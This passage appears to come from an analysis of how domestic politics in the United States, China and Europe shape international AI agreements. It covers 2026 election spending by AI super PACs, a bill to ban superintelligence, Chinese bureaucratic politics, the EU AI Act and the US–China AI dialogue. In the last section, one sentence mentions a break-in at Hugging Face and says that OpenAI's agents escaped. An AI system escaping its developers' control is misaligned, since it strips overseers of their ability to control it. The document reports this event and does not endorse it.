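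Researchers could test this directly with a conjoint experiment on a training cap. It could vary whether China takes part, whether foreign inspectors may enter data centres, how much the cap costs each household and what happens after a violation. It should also let people choose no treaty, as a ratifier can. A 2015 study by Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto gives some reason to trust the answers. It compared survey experiments with real Swiss referendums on whether to grant foreigners citizenship. The best design, which showed people pairs of applicants, estimated the effects of applicants' traits to within about 2 percentage points of those in the referendums, on average. But Swiss voters knew what citizenship was, whereas most people have never had to think about a limit on training compute.

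## How domestic pressure works in the United States and in China

A cap on frontier training depends most on the consent of the United States and China. In both countries, public demand has to pass through political institutions before it can affect what the government signs. Americans could act on their views of AI on 3 November 2026, when they elected a new House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Investors and developers who disagreed about AI rules spent heavily on those elections, so the results are a rough test of whether voters' views or campaign money had more influence. Chinese citizens cannot vote the ruling party out of office, so their demands have to reach the leadership by other routes.

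### Voters and money in the 2026 elections

Most of the AI money went through two networks of super PACs, political committees that can spend without limit if they do not coordinate with a candidate. One network, Leading the Future, wants light national rules that override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also among its largest donors (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The other, Public First, wants stricter rules, and its donors include Amodei of Anthropic, who gave $1 million (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit linked to Public First, on condition that none of the money went to elections.

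| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Win rate | 85% | 59% |

NDTV Profit published these figures while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. One was in Mississippi, where Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith lost a week later, according to CNA's *Democrat Colom wins Mississippi Senate seat*. Stan cites a tracker that counts only $79 million in spending by all AI super PACs on House and Senate races. The networks' own totals are higher, probably in part because they include other spending, such as the $2 million Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race.

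Leading the Future's higher win rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were going to win anyway. In a hypothetical example, a group backs 40 candidates in safe seats, each with a 97 per cent chance of winning, and 8 in even contests. Even if its money has no effect, it can expect about 43 of the 48 to win. Sledge calculated shortly before election day that only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

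Political scientists have struggled for decades to measure how campaign spending affects votes. In 1978 Gary Jacobson found that members of Congress who spent more on re-election did worse, because they spent most when they were in danger of losing. In 1994 Steven Levitt addressed this problem by comparing House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. He found that spending an extra $100,000 gained a candidate less than a third of a percentage point of the vote. Money may well matter more in primaries, where voters can't use party labels to choose between candidates.

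The most expensive AI contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI safety. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher even though the group supporting Bores spent more, so the result does not show that money prevailed over voters. It also does not show that voters wanted weaker rules, because Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too.

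Leading the Future seems to have lost some of its donors because of the primary. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million, NDTV Profit reports. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not give again.

Leading the Future spent more on the Senate race in South Carolina than on any other close race in November, putting between $4 million and $5 million behind the Republican, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a heavily Republican state. Candidates could evidently now attack their opponents over AI money. But Democrats gained nine Senate seats in that election, including one in Mississippi, a state President Trump had won by nearly 23 points in 2024. Scott Colom, who won the Mississippi seat, told Reuters that voters felt betrayed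 by policies such as the war in Iran, which had raised fuel prices. Similar anger might have elected Andrews regardless of campaign spending.

People from leading AI developers funded both sides of the election, so it was not really a contest between the public and the industry. Winners backed by Public First included Scott Wiener, who wrote the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. They will probably push for stricter domestic rules, but those would fall far short of an international cap on training. Voters who wanted such a cap would have struggled to find a candidate in either network who was campaigning for one.

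Campaign money may also have more influence after an election than during it. Leading the Future cannot rely on everyone it helped. Byron Donalds, whom it backed in Florida, publicly supported state AI rules that its funders oppose, and Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. But its funders mostly want to prevent legislation, which is easier than passing it. Thirty-four senators are enough to block a treaty, even if they oppose it for different reasons.

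### What voters said about AI, and what they voted on

In NBC's national exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes broad AI regulation, lists results from three states that Republicans usually win.

| Share of voters | Ohio | Texas | Mississippi |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote | 55% | 57% | 53% |
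| AI will hurt society | 58% | 56% | 55% |

AI ranks much lower in other polls, largely because they let voters name only one issue as the most important. In an October survey by the New York Times and Siena, fewer than 1 per cent of voters called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress, and in a Gallup poll the subject came tenth out of eleven.

Even 1 per cent of voters can decide a very close election. Colom won Mississippi by about 0.5 percentage points. If 1 per cent of voters had chosen on AI alone, and three quarters of them had picked Colom instead of splitting evenly, they would have accounted for his entire margin. In most states, a group that small would not have changed the result. Voters who called AI a major factor were more likely to vote Democratic, but many of them would presumably have done so anyway.

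The closest thing to a direct vote on AI was a set of local ballot measures on data centres. Reported results differ. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures, while Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, says that 46 of 47 communities voted for limits, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that about 33 of 45 restrictive measures passed. All three counts show that voters clearly favoured limits, but 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, so the results are weaker evidence about the rest of the country.

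The votes are even weaker evidence about attitudes to frontier training. Landes attributes them mainly to power bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. The measures fit that explanation, since some banned data centres and others only changed zoning or required approval. Someone who opposes a nearby data centre might be happy for a company to train the same model in another state.

Politicians can nevertheless use these votes to support much larger demands. In a Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders cited them while calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities in most fields. Earlier in the year he had proposed a moratorium on new data centres, which would have acted as a crude national limit on computing power. People worried about their electricity bills could form a coalition with those who fear that AI threatens humanity, but it might split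 if a developer offered to pay for the electricity.

Local limits could also move training abroad. The Cato Institute points to Google's $15 billion expansion of data centres in Malaysia. If American towns keep refusing data centres, American companies will train more models in countries where American voters have no say, which will make an international agreement more useful to anyone who wants a cap.

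### A bill to ban superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the most far-reaching attempt to turn public fear into law. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had issued safety rules.

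The Standard reports that the House bill would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the new department's secretary would adjust each year. During the pause, companies could not train or modify these systems, or deploy any they had not already released. After the pause, developers would submit plans before starting work and need federal approval before releasing a model to the public. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

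The threshold matches the one in the EU's AI Act, but this bill would halt development above it instead of adding duties. The threshold is about one-thirtieth of the cap of 10^26.5 operations that the hypothetical two-thirds Senate would barely accept. The length of the pause would depend on politics. A president who wanted development to resume would have a reason to staff the department quickly, and a Senate that wanted a long pause could delay confirming its secretary.

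Sanders and Casar narrowed their proposed ban on artificial superintelligence before they introduced it. Their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Three weeks later, Sanders's press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also covered AI capable of disempowering humanity, but under the later wording, a system that only equalled human performance would no longer count as superintelligence based on ability alone.

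The ban also covers systems with certain warning signs, such as the ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Regulators would have to decide how much of each ability would trigger the ban. A strict reading of "deceive humans" might include models already on sale.

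The bill would also require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. The sponsors' summary describes export controls as another means to the same end. Congress can press a president to negotiate, as the Senate did in 1921 before the Washington naval talks, but it cannot conduct the talks itself or make the president want them to succeed.

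Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. Such a pause would weaken the US bargaining position, because China would get much of what it wanted from a treaty without signing one. But it would also give American developers the same reason to want a treaty that DuPont had, unless they got the law repealed first.

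Several employees of AI companies endorsed Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, though their employers have not gone nearly as far. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying "we shouldn't be playing such games". The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi, praised the sponsors but called for a more measured approach.

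Neither bill got out of committee under the Republican majority, and unpassed bills expire when a Congress ends. Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Democrats will then run the committees and can hold hearings and votes. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants the pause and the ban at the top of the party's agenda from the first day.

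### What the White House did instead

President Trump responded to the same fears with a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, six days after Sanders introduced his bill, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

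Companies often regulate themselves to avoid stricter laws. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett argued in 2000 that if voters are likely to organise and win a costly rule, a company can save money by making a cheaper improvement first, so that fewer voters think a campaign is worth the trouble. As evidence, they found that toxic emissions fell faster in American states with more members of environmental groups. Public pressure can therefore change what companies do even when no law is passed.

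The accord fits this explanation, although the companies probably had mixed motives, since some of their leaders had already asked for binding rules. Moravcsik would also expect this kind of accord when demand is strong but vague. The accord could lead to better laws if auditors find serious faults and publish them, but if they report only to the companies, it may reassure voters without giving a foreign government anything to check.

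The administration has also avoided compulsion in its executive orders. Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licences for models before release. An order of June 2026 invites developers to let the government test their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, but they can decline.

### Eleven Republican senators

The new Senate will have 56 Democrats, counting the independents who sit with them, and 44 Republicans, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*. The table shows how many Republican votes different kinds of decisions would need if every Democrat voted in favour.

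| Decision | Senate votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| End debate on an ordinary bill | 60 | 4 |
| Consent to a treaty, if all senators vote | 67 | 11 |
| Override a president's veto, if all senators vote | 67, and two thirds of the House | 11 |

Before the election, a treaty would have needed 20 Republican votes. The voters who gave Democrats nine more seats cared mostly about issues other than AI, so the Senate may have moved closer to approving a cap without much change in Americans' views on AI. But many of the remaining Republicans hold safe seats and may be harder to persuade than those who lost. Some Democrats would also oppose a cap, and the treaty would need one more Republican vote for each Democrat who did.

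Winning eleven Republican votes is possible, since thirteen Republicans voted for New START in 2010. Some Republicans also support AI oversight. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes a 2025 bill by Republican senator Josh Hawley that would make developers submit their most powerful models for federal testing or pay at least $1 million a day. In September 2026, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up bills on AI oversight, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. But accepting foreign inspectors is a much bigger step than testing American models, and a senator who supports testing could still reject inspectors.

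These votes matter for a treaty only if the president submits one, and Trump, who opposes international control of AI, is in office until January 2029. If he changed his mind, he would probably find the eleven votes more easily than a dovish successor would, because his past opposition would reassure skeptics, as Nixon's anti-communism did when he opened relations with China. A president who instead asked both houses to pass a law approving an agreement would need only four Republicans.

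### How demand reaches China's leaders

In China, a public demand matters if it helps or threatens something the Communist Party's leaders already care about, such as economic growth, military strength, control over information and, above all, keeping the Party in power. Leaders do not need majority support, but they worry about anger that could lead to street protests.

Air pollution is an example of how domestic pressure can work in China. In the winter of 2011 and again in January 2013, thick smog over Beijing provoked an outcry online. The government published a national clean-air plan in September 2013, with targets for cutting fine particles by 2017, and Beijing met its target. Cleaner air required burning less coal, which also reduced carbon dioxide emissions. That probably made it easier for Xi to promise President Obama in November 2014 that China's emissions would peak by about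 2030. In effect, public demand for cleaner air had enlarged China's win-set in climate talks.

People cannot see the risk of losing control of a frontier AI model the way they can see smog, and few in China seem to be demanding a cap on training. They might object more readily to losing their jobs. In 2024, a taxi company in Wuhan asked officials to limit driverless taxis, which were taking its customers. Such pressure would probably lead to limits on how companies use AI in particular trades, but it would give a Chinese negotiator no reason to accept a training cap.

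Scientists may have a better chance of getting frontier risk onto the agenda. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, has signed international statements on limits that AI should not cross, and he has the standing to get officials' attention. In April 2025 Xi told a Politburo study session that AI brought unprecedented risks and called for early warning and emergency response systems. Later that year China's cybersecurity standards committee included loss of control in an official AI risk framework. Both steps make it easier for an official to raise the subject, though neither shows that Xi would accept a cap.

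### Ministries, companies and local officials

A Chinese position on frontier AI has to satisfy many bodies with different duties. The table draws on Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which maps these bodies. The last column is a guess based on what each body does.

| Body | Main responsibilities | Likely view of a training cap |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | Online content, data, clearance of AI services | For stronger control at home, against foreign inspectors |
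| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning, data centres, chip projects | Against anything that slows investment |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy, technical standards | Against, unless Chinese firms can still catch up |
| Security ministries | Cybercrime, intelligence | For limits on dangerous models, against foreign access |
| Armed forces | Military uses | Against, unless the American military is bound too |
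| Foreign Ministry | International talks | For an agreement that gives China a leading role |

The Chinese diplomats who would negotiate a cap have some of the least power over the other parts of government involved. The Foreign Ministry can speak for China on broad principles, but according to Asia Society it lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the planning commission, the regulators or the armed forces. Authority is also divided at the top. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, oversees the internet regulators, while Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang is responsible for science and innovation. Asia Society sees this division as deliberate, because it stops any one official from controlling the whole field. It also leaves Xi to settle disputes.

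Chinese companies have less power than American ones to block a rule, but they can still change its content. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published a draft regulation that would have made providers of generative AI guarantee the accuracy of their training data, which no company could do. Companies and academics objected. Three months later, the agency issued the final version jointly with six other bodies, including the planning commission. That version required providers only to take effective measures to improve accuracy. It also exempted models that developers do not offer to the public, so it limits deployment but does not cover training for a company's own use.

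China's leadership can override companies. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares two days before trading was due to begin, after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in public. No American president could do this so easily to a leading developer. But the leadership also wants Chinese developers to succeed, and in February 2025 it invited the founder of DeepSeek to a meeting with Xi. A company that the Party regards as a national asset can influence policy without funding election campaigns.

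Local officials are another obstacle, mainly to carrying out an agreement. The central government rewards them for growth and investment, so they often protect companies that provide both. During the campaign for cleaner air, officials in the provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and switched off monitors. That changed only after Beijing sent its own inspectors. Guizhou has built an industry around cloud data centres, and Anhui is home to iFlytek, a large AI company. Officials there would have similar reasons to help a developer hide a training run.

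Weak local enforcement has already damaged one agreement between China and the United States. In February 1995 China promised to act against the copying of American music, films and software, but factories in the south kept pressing illegal discs. The United States threatened sanctions, and in June 1996 China closed fifteen factories under a second agreement. The political scientist Andrew Mertha, who studied these disputes, found that American pressure could change China's national laws but had much less effect on whether local agencies enforced them. An American senator would find it hard to tell such involuntary defection from deliberate cheating, and might not care about the difference.

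Some treaty plans depend on a kind of regulator that China does not have. *A Narrow Path*, published in 2024 by the campaign group ControlAI, relies on national regulators independent enough from politicians to shut down training runs and dissolve companies. Chinese regulators work under Party leadership and tend to enforce rules in campaigns, strictly for some months and loosely afterwards. If a frontier developer became a priority for the leadership, regulators would be extremely unlikely to close it on their own authority.

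China's civil nuclear industry is a more realistic model for enforcing a training cap. Its safety regulator belongs to a government ministry, yet the system has a fairly good record, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit some of its civilian sites. The system relies on technical competence and outside checks rather than political independence. The Party could also help enforce a cap through the committees it already has inside technology companies. However, the regulator, the committees and the companies would all stop cooperating at once if the leadership decided that the cap no longer suited it.

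### Protests that the state permits or stops

In *Powerful Patriots* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss shows how Chinese leaders can sometimes credibly claim that their public forbids a concession, which Putnam thought was hard for dictators to do. Nationalist protests are dangerous for these leaders because a crowd protesting against a foreign government may turn on its own. Allowing a protest therefore shows that the leaders are willing to take a risk, and the longer it lasts, the harder it is for them to back down. Stopping a protest shows that they want to settle.

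She compares two crises between China and the United States. In May 1999, during the war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The Chinese authorities let students march on the American embassy in Beijing and supplied buses. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter pilot died when his aircraft collided with an American spy plane near Hainan. This time the authorities kept protesters off the streets, which helped both governments resolve the dispute.

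An example with invented numbers shows why the signal is believable. Suppose an American offer is worth 3 to a Chinese leader, better terms would be worth 6, and no deal is worth 0. If he allows protests, accepting the original offer will cost him an extra 4 in public anger. It is then worth −1 to him, so he would rather have no deal. But the protests also have a one in ten chance of becoming unrest that would cost him 20, which is 2 on average. If q is the chance that Washington improves its offer, allowing protests pays only when

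6q − 2 > 3

The chance must therefore be above 83 per cent. A bluffing leader would rarely take that risk, so American officials who understand this should take the protests seriously.

In talks on frontier AI, Chinese leaders could most easily draw on public anger about American chip controls. They might use that anger to demand access to chips in return for accepting a cap. It would not help anyone who wanted a stricter cap, because nationalist protest can only narrow what China will accept. The authorities would almost certainly stop a march in favour of limiting Chinese AI before it had any effect.

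People in China sometimes protest successfully without permission. In November 2022 crowds in several cities demonstrated against Covid lockdowns, and within two weeks the government had dropped most of its restrictions. The virus was already spreading beyond control and the economy was suffering, so the protests may only have sped up a change that was coming anyway. Covid rules also affected almost everyone every day, whereas a decision to adopt or reject a limit on AI training would affect the daily lives of very few people.

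Chinese leaders would also have to explain an agreement at home. In survey experiments published in 2019, Weiss and Allan Dafoe found that Chinese respondents disapproved more of inaction in a territorial dispute if the government had first explicitly threatened force. They approved more of restraint when the government said that restraint would bring success later. Xi could defend a training cap in the same way, as a pause that lets China grow stronger. American senators would hear that argument too, and opponents of a cap would be telling them the same thing.

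### Expertise without authority

Even leaders who wanted an agreement would need officials who could carry it out. Asia Society argues that in both countries, the agencies that can give orders do not know how to test frontier models, and the experts who can test them have no authority.

In the United States, the main group of experts works at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It tests models for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, but only with their consent, and it cannot stop a release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations temporarily. The National Security Agency is more powerful, but it mainly works on intelligence and cyber operations.

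China has no equivalent of CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents Chinese researchers abroad, is a network of institutes. It does not test models itself, but some of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory. These members have no power over developers and less access to them than CAISI has. If negotiators agreed that neither country would train a model with some dangerous ability, it is unclear who in Beijing would decide whether a Chinese model had that ability.

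Asia Society concludes that support from the two presidents produces a channel for talking but no lasting process. Its evidence is the two countries' first official talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. Generalist diplomats and security officials ran the talks, which did not continue after the American presidency changed hands. However, Trump abandoned many of Biden's policies, including some backed by large, expert agencies, so the lack of experts may not be why the talks ended.

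Weak demand may also explain part of the gap. Britain set up an institute to test frontier models within months of deciding to do so in 2023. The American and Chinese governments have far more money and staff, and either could give a testing body legal powers if its leaders treated the matter as urgent. American voters could help without waiting for a treaty, since Congress decides CAISI's budget and could make testing compulsory. Requiring tests would take 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto.

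### What outsiders cannot see in Beijing

In the United States, public records such as senators' votes and super PAC donations show much of who wanted what. In China, the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee argue in private and announce a common position, so outsiders cannot tell why China has declined to offer a training cap. Xi may not fear frontier AI, he may fear it but expect the Americans to cheat, or the planners and the armed forces may have talked him out of a cap. Each explanation calls for a different American response. Evidence of danger might help if Xi does not fear frontier AI, and inspections might help if he expects cheating. If the planners and the armed forces talked him out of a cap, the Americans might have to offer chips or investment.

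The absence of visible public demand is just as hard to interpret. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors left much criticism of the government online but deleted posts that might bring people together to act. A shared fear of superintelligence in China might therefore appear in scattered comments and never become a campaign. Officials also try to deal with anger before it spreads, so a demand can succeed without leaving evidence researchers could count.

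Some useful signs do become public. Changes between the draft and final versions of a regulation show which ministries and companies got their way. The choice of delegates to talks with the United States shows how the leadership sees the problem. In 2024 China sent officials from the Foreign Ministry's North America department, not its arms control department. Asia Society is watching whether Zeng Yi, a safety researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, joins the next team. His presence would suggest that somebody in Beijing wanted technical answers, but he could not promise that any ministry would act on them.

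## Whose preferences shaped the AI agreements reached so far

Outsiders cannot observe the debates in Beijing, but they can compare what governments asked for in AI talks with what they got. The EU's rules on general-purpose models and a Council of Europe convention are legally binding. A series of summits and the US–China talks of 2026 have produced only political commitments, one of them unwritten.

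Each of the four accounts can be tested against these cases. If domestic approval matters most, the governments facing the hardest votes at home should have insisted on exemptions. If organised interests and bargaining power set the terms, governments should have argued for what suited their companies, and those that needed a deal least should have got the best terms. If leaders and rivalry decide, rivals should have agreed only on things that don't affect the race, and policy should have changed with leaders even when public opinion did not. If the fourth account is right, at least one government must have changed what it wanted along the way.

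### The EU's rules on general-purpose models

The AI Act is an EU law, not a treaty, but member governments had to negotiate it with one another and then with the European Parliament. The Commission's 2021 draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models. In May 2022 France, which then chaired the Council, proposed some. ChatGPT came out that November, and in June 2023 Parliament voted for obligations for all "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build products.

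By October 2023, negotiators were moving towards light duties for most models and heavier ones for the most powerful. Then France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules on the models themselves. In a joint paper that November, they asked for "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first.

Voters had not asked for this. In a spring 2024 Eurobarometer survey, 84 per cent of Europeans agreed that AI at work needs careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. In Lundgren and Tallberg's later experiment, only the British put more weight on safety than the Germans. But few people probably had a view on foundation models in particular.

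Two young companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, certainly lobbied. Mistral, founded in Paris in spring 2023, raised €105 million within weeks. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was one of its shareholders and advisers, and argued that the EU's AI Act threatened European developers. Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, announced more than $500 million in funding in the same month as the joint paper, with SAP and Bosch among its backers. Larger companies lobbied too. Chatham House, a British think tank, reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by over 50 per cent in the four years to 2025, when it reached $175 million.

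Businesses disagreed, though. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, wanted duties on the companies that make the models. Otherwise, its members would have had to answer for faults in models they had only bought access to.

France, Germany and Italy needed only one other government, of any size, to block the law in the Council. A blocking group must include at least four states with more than 35 per cent of the EU's population, and these three have about 47 per cent. But Parliament also had to approve the text, and its negotiators insisted on binding duties. With European elections due in June 2024, a failure to agree could have delayed the whole Act for a long time.

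The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. If training a model takes more than 10^25 operations, its developer must also test it for serious risks, report incidents and protect it against theft. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

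Chatham House concludes that France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken these rules. That is fair when the rules are compared with Parliament's version. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, openly released models are exempt from some of the duties, and no European company had then released a model above the threshold. But the three governments had asked that models face no binding rules at all, and they did not get that. Three days after the deal, President Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced.

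Moravcsik's theory explains France well. France proposed duties in 2022 but opposed them in 2023, once it had Mistral to protect. The theory is less convincing about Italy, which took the same position without a comparable company. The French reversal also fits the fourth account, because France's aims changed during the negotiations, although the cause seems to have been the new company rather than the talks themselves. Putnam's model explains why binding duties survived, since any deal had to lie within Parliament's win-set.

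Governments can also misjudge whose interests they are defending. In February 2024, a few weeks after all 27 EU governments had backed the EU's AI Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. This angered members of the European Parliament who had heard Mistral described as Europe's alternative to the American companies.

### A convention that lets states choose how to treat companies

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its members negotiated the Framework Convention on AI between 2022 and 2024, together with the EU and eleven outside states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Early in 2023 the negotiators moved the drafting into a group open only to potential parties to the treaty, reportedly at the request of the United States. Campaign groups could no longer attend the drafting sessions, so outsiders know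 less about who proposed what.

The main dispute was whether the convention should bind private companies or only public authorities. The United States wanted it to bind only public authorities, and Britain, Canada and Israel reportedly leaned the same way. The European Commission opposed a general exemption for companies. In January 2024, more than a hundred campaign groups and academics published a letter against such an exemption. Few voters in any country are likely to have heard of the negotiations.

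Article 3 contains the compromise. Every party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party must address the risks, either by applying the convention's obligations to them directly or by taking "other appropriate measures" that serve the same purpose. It declares its choice when it signs or ratifies.

This is roughly what Putnam's model would predict. President Biden could tell federal agencies how to use AI by executive order, but he could not impose the convention's duties on all companies without Congress, which had passed no general law on AI. The EU had already agreed on the AI Act, so a convention that bound companies would have required little new legislation there. But the second account predicts the same American position, because the companies with the most to lose from binding rules were American. The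 two explanations are hard to separate because the drafting sessions were closed.

The United States also had the stronger bargaining position, as in the Nash example, because it could easily do without the convention. A convention that left out most of the leading AI developers would have been worth much less to the Europeans.

The convention opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed on the first day, along with six smaller European states, and Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025. It enters into force only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. A year after it opened, no signatory had ratified it.

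The Europeans in effect made a concession to get an American signature, and within five months the United States had a president with no interest in the convention. Delegates at the law of the sea talks had a similar experience with Reagan. Governments that weaken a treaty to win over a reluctant state would do better to make the concession depend on that state's ratification.

Even a fully ratified convention would do little about frontier training. It does not apply to research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It also excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Realists would expect governments to keep control of these subjects.

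### The summits from Bletchley to Delhi

Summit declarations need no legislative vote, so they show more directly what leaders are willing to say. At Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that acknowledged the risk of catastrophic harm from frontier AI. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the EU and 27 countries promised to work on thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe, and to have proposals ready before the next summit. China did not sign that statement. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish safety frameworks.

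The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, did not adopt any thresholds. About sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. The British government gave almost the opposite reason, saying the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and included too little on national security.

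A text that one government rejects as too strict and another as too weak is a good example of the second kind of division Putnam described. But the British explanation may be incomplete, because ministers also wanted to stay close to the Trump administration. British voters were not an obstacle to stricter rules. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI in January 2025, 87 per cent supported a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them.

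In February 2026, more than eighty governments, including those of the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a declaration at a summit in Delhi. The declaration listed voluntary projects and contained no limits on frontier models. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI.

The number of signatories roughly tripled between 2023 and 2026, while the texts moved away from catastrophic risk. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) expected something like this in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, arguing that arrangements with more countries have less common ground and that close allies would cooperate most deeply. The hosts' priorities also mattered. Britain wanted a summit on safety, France wanted one that would attract investment, and India wanted to talk about development.

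The third account best explains the agreements reached so far. American policy reversed between Bletchley and Paris with the change of president, while nothing in the polls suggests that the American public had stopped worrying about AI. Organised interests help explain why the declarations were so vague, since Moravcsik expects a diffuse wish for safety to produce little more than vague declarations. Bletchley supports the fourth account because it came within a year of ChatGPT, but what followed is harder for that account to explain. Governments kept meeting for more than two years while models became much more capable, yet their joint statements about the dangers grew weaker.

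### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The US–China talks began before the break-in at Hugging Face, so the break-in cannot have started them. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on 19 May that Trump and Xi had agreed to the dialogue during Trump's visit to Beijing, about two months before OpenAI's agents escaped. The break-in may still have made an incident channel seem more urgent.

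A more likely trigger is the arrival of models that are very good at finding software flaws. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that in May Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a sudden jump in ability with Anthropic's Mythos model and expected similar jumps from Google and OpenAI. His department was helping the eleven largest American banks repair their systems. In the same interview, he doubted there would be talks with China if China were leading. He wanted to put American practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world".

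Chinese scholars saw other reasons to talk. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned in May that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. A warning channel would help prevent that mistake even if neither country slowed its AI development, so rivals could both want one.

China and the United States held the first session of their AI dialogue in September as part of their trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Diplomats and security officials led the AI talks in 2024. Economic officials have more authority over chips and investment, but they are an odd choice to discuss losing control of a model.

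Before the Washington summit, American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). At the summit, Xi called for safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Each government then published its own account of the result. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains the Chinese text, which lists AI seventh. The table compares the September texts with what each side said after the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

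| Subject | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warning channel | For "SI incidents", with no definition | For "AI incidents", with no definition |
| Human control, after Shenzhen | Humans must take part in military decisions | AI must always remain under human control |
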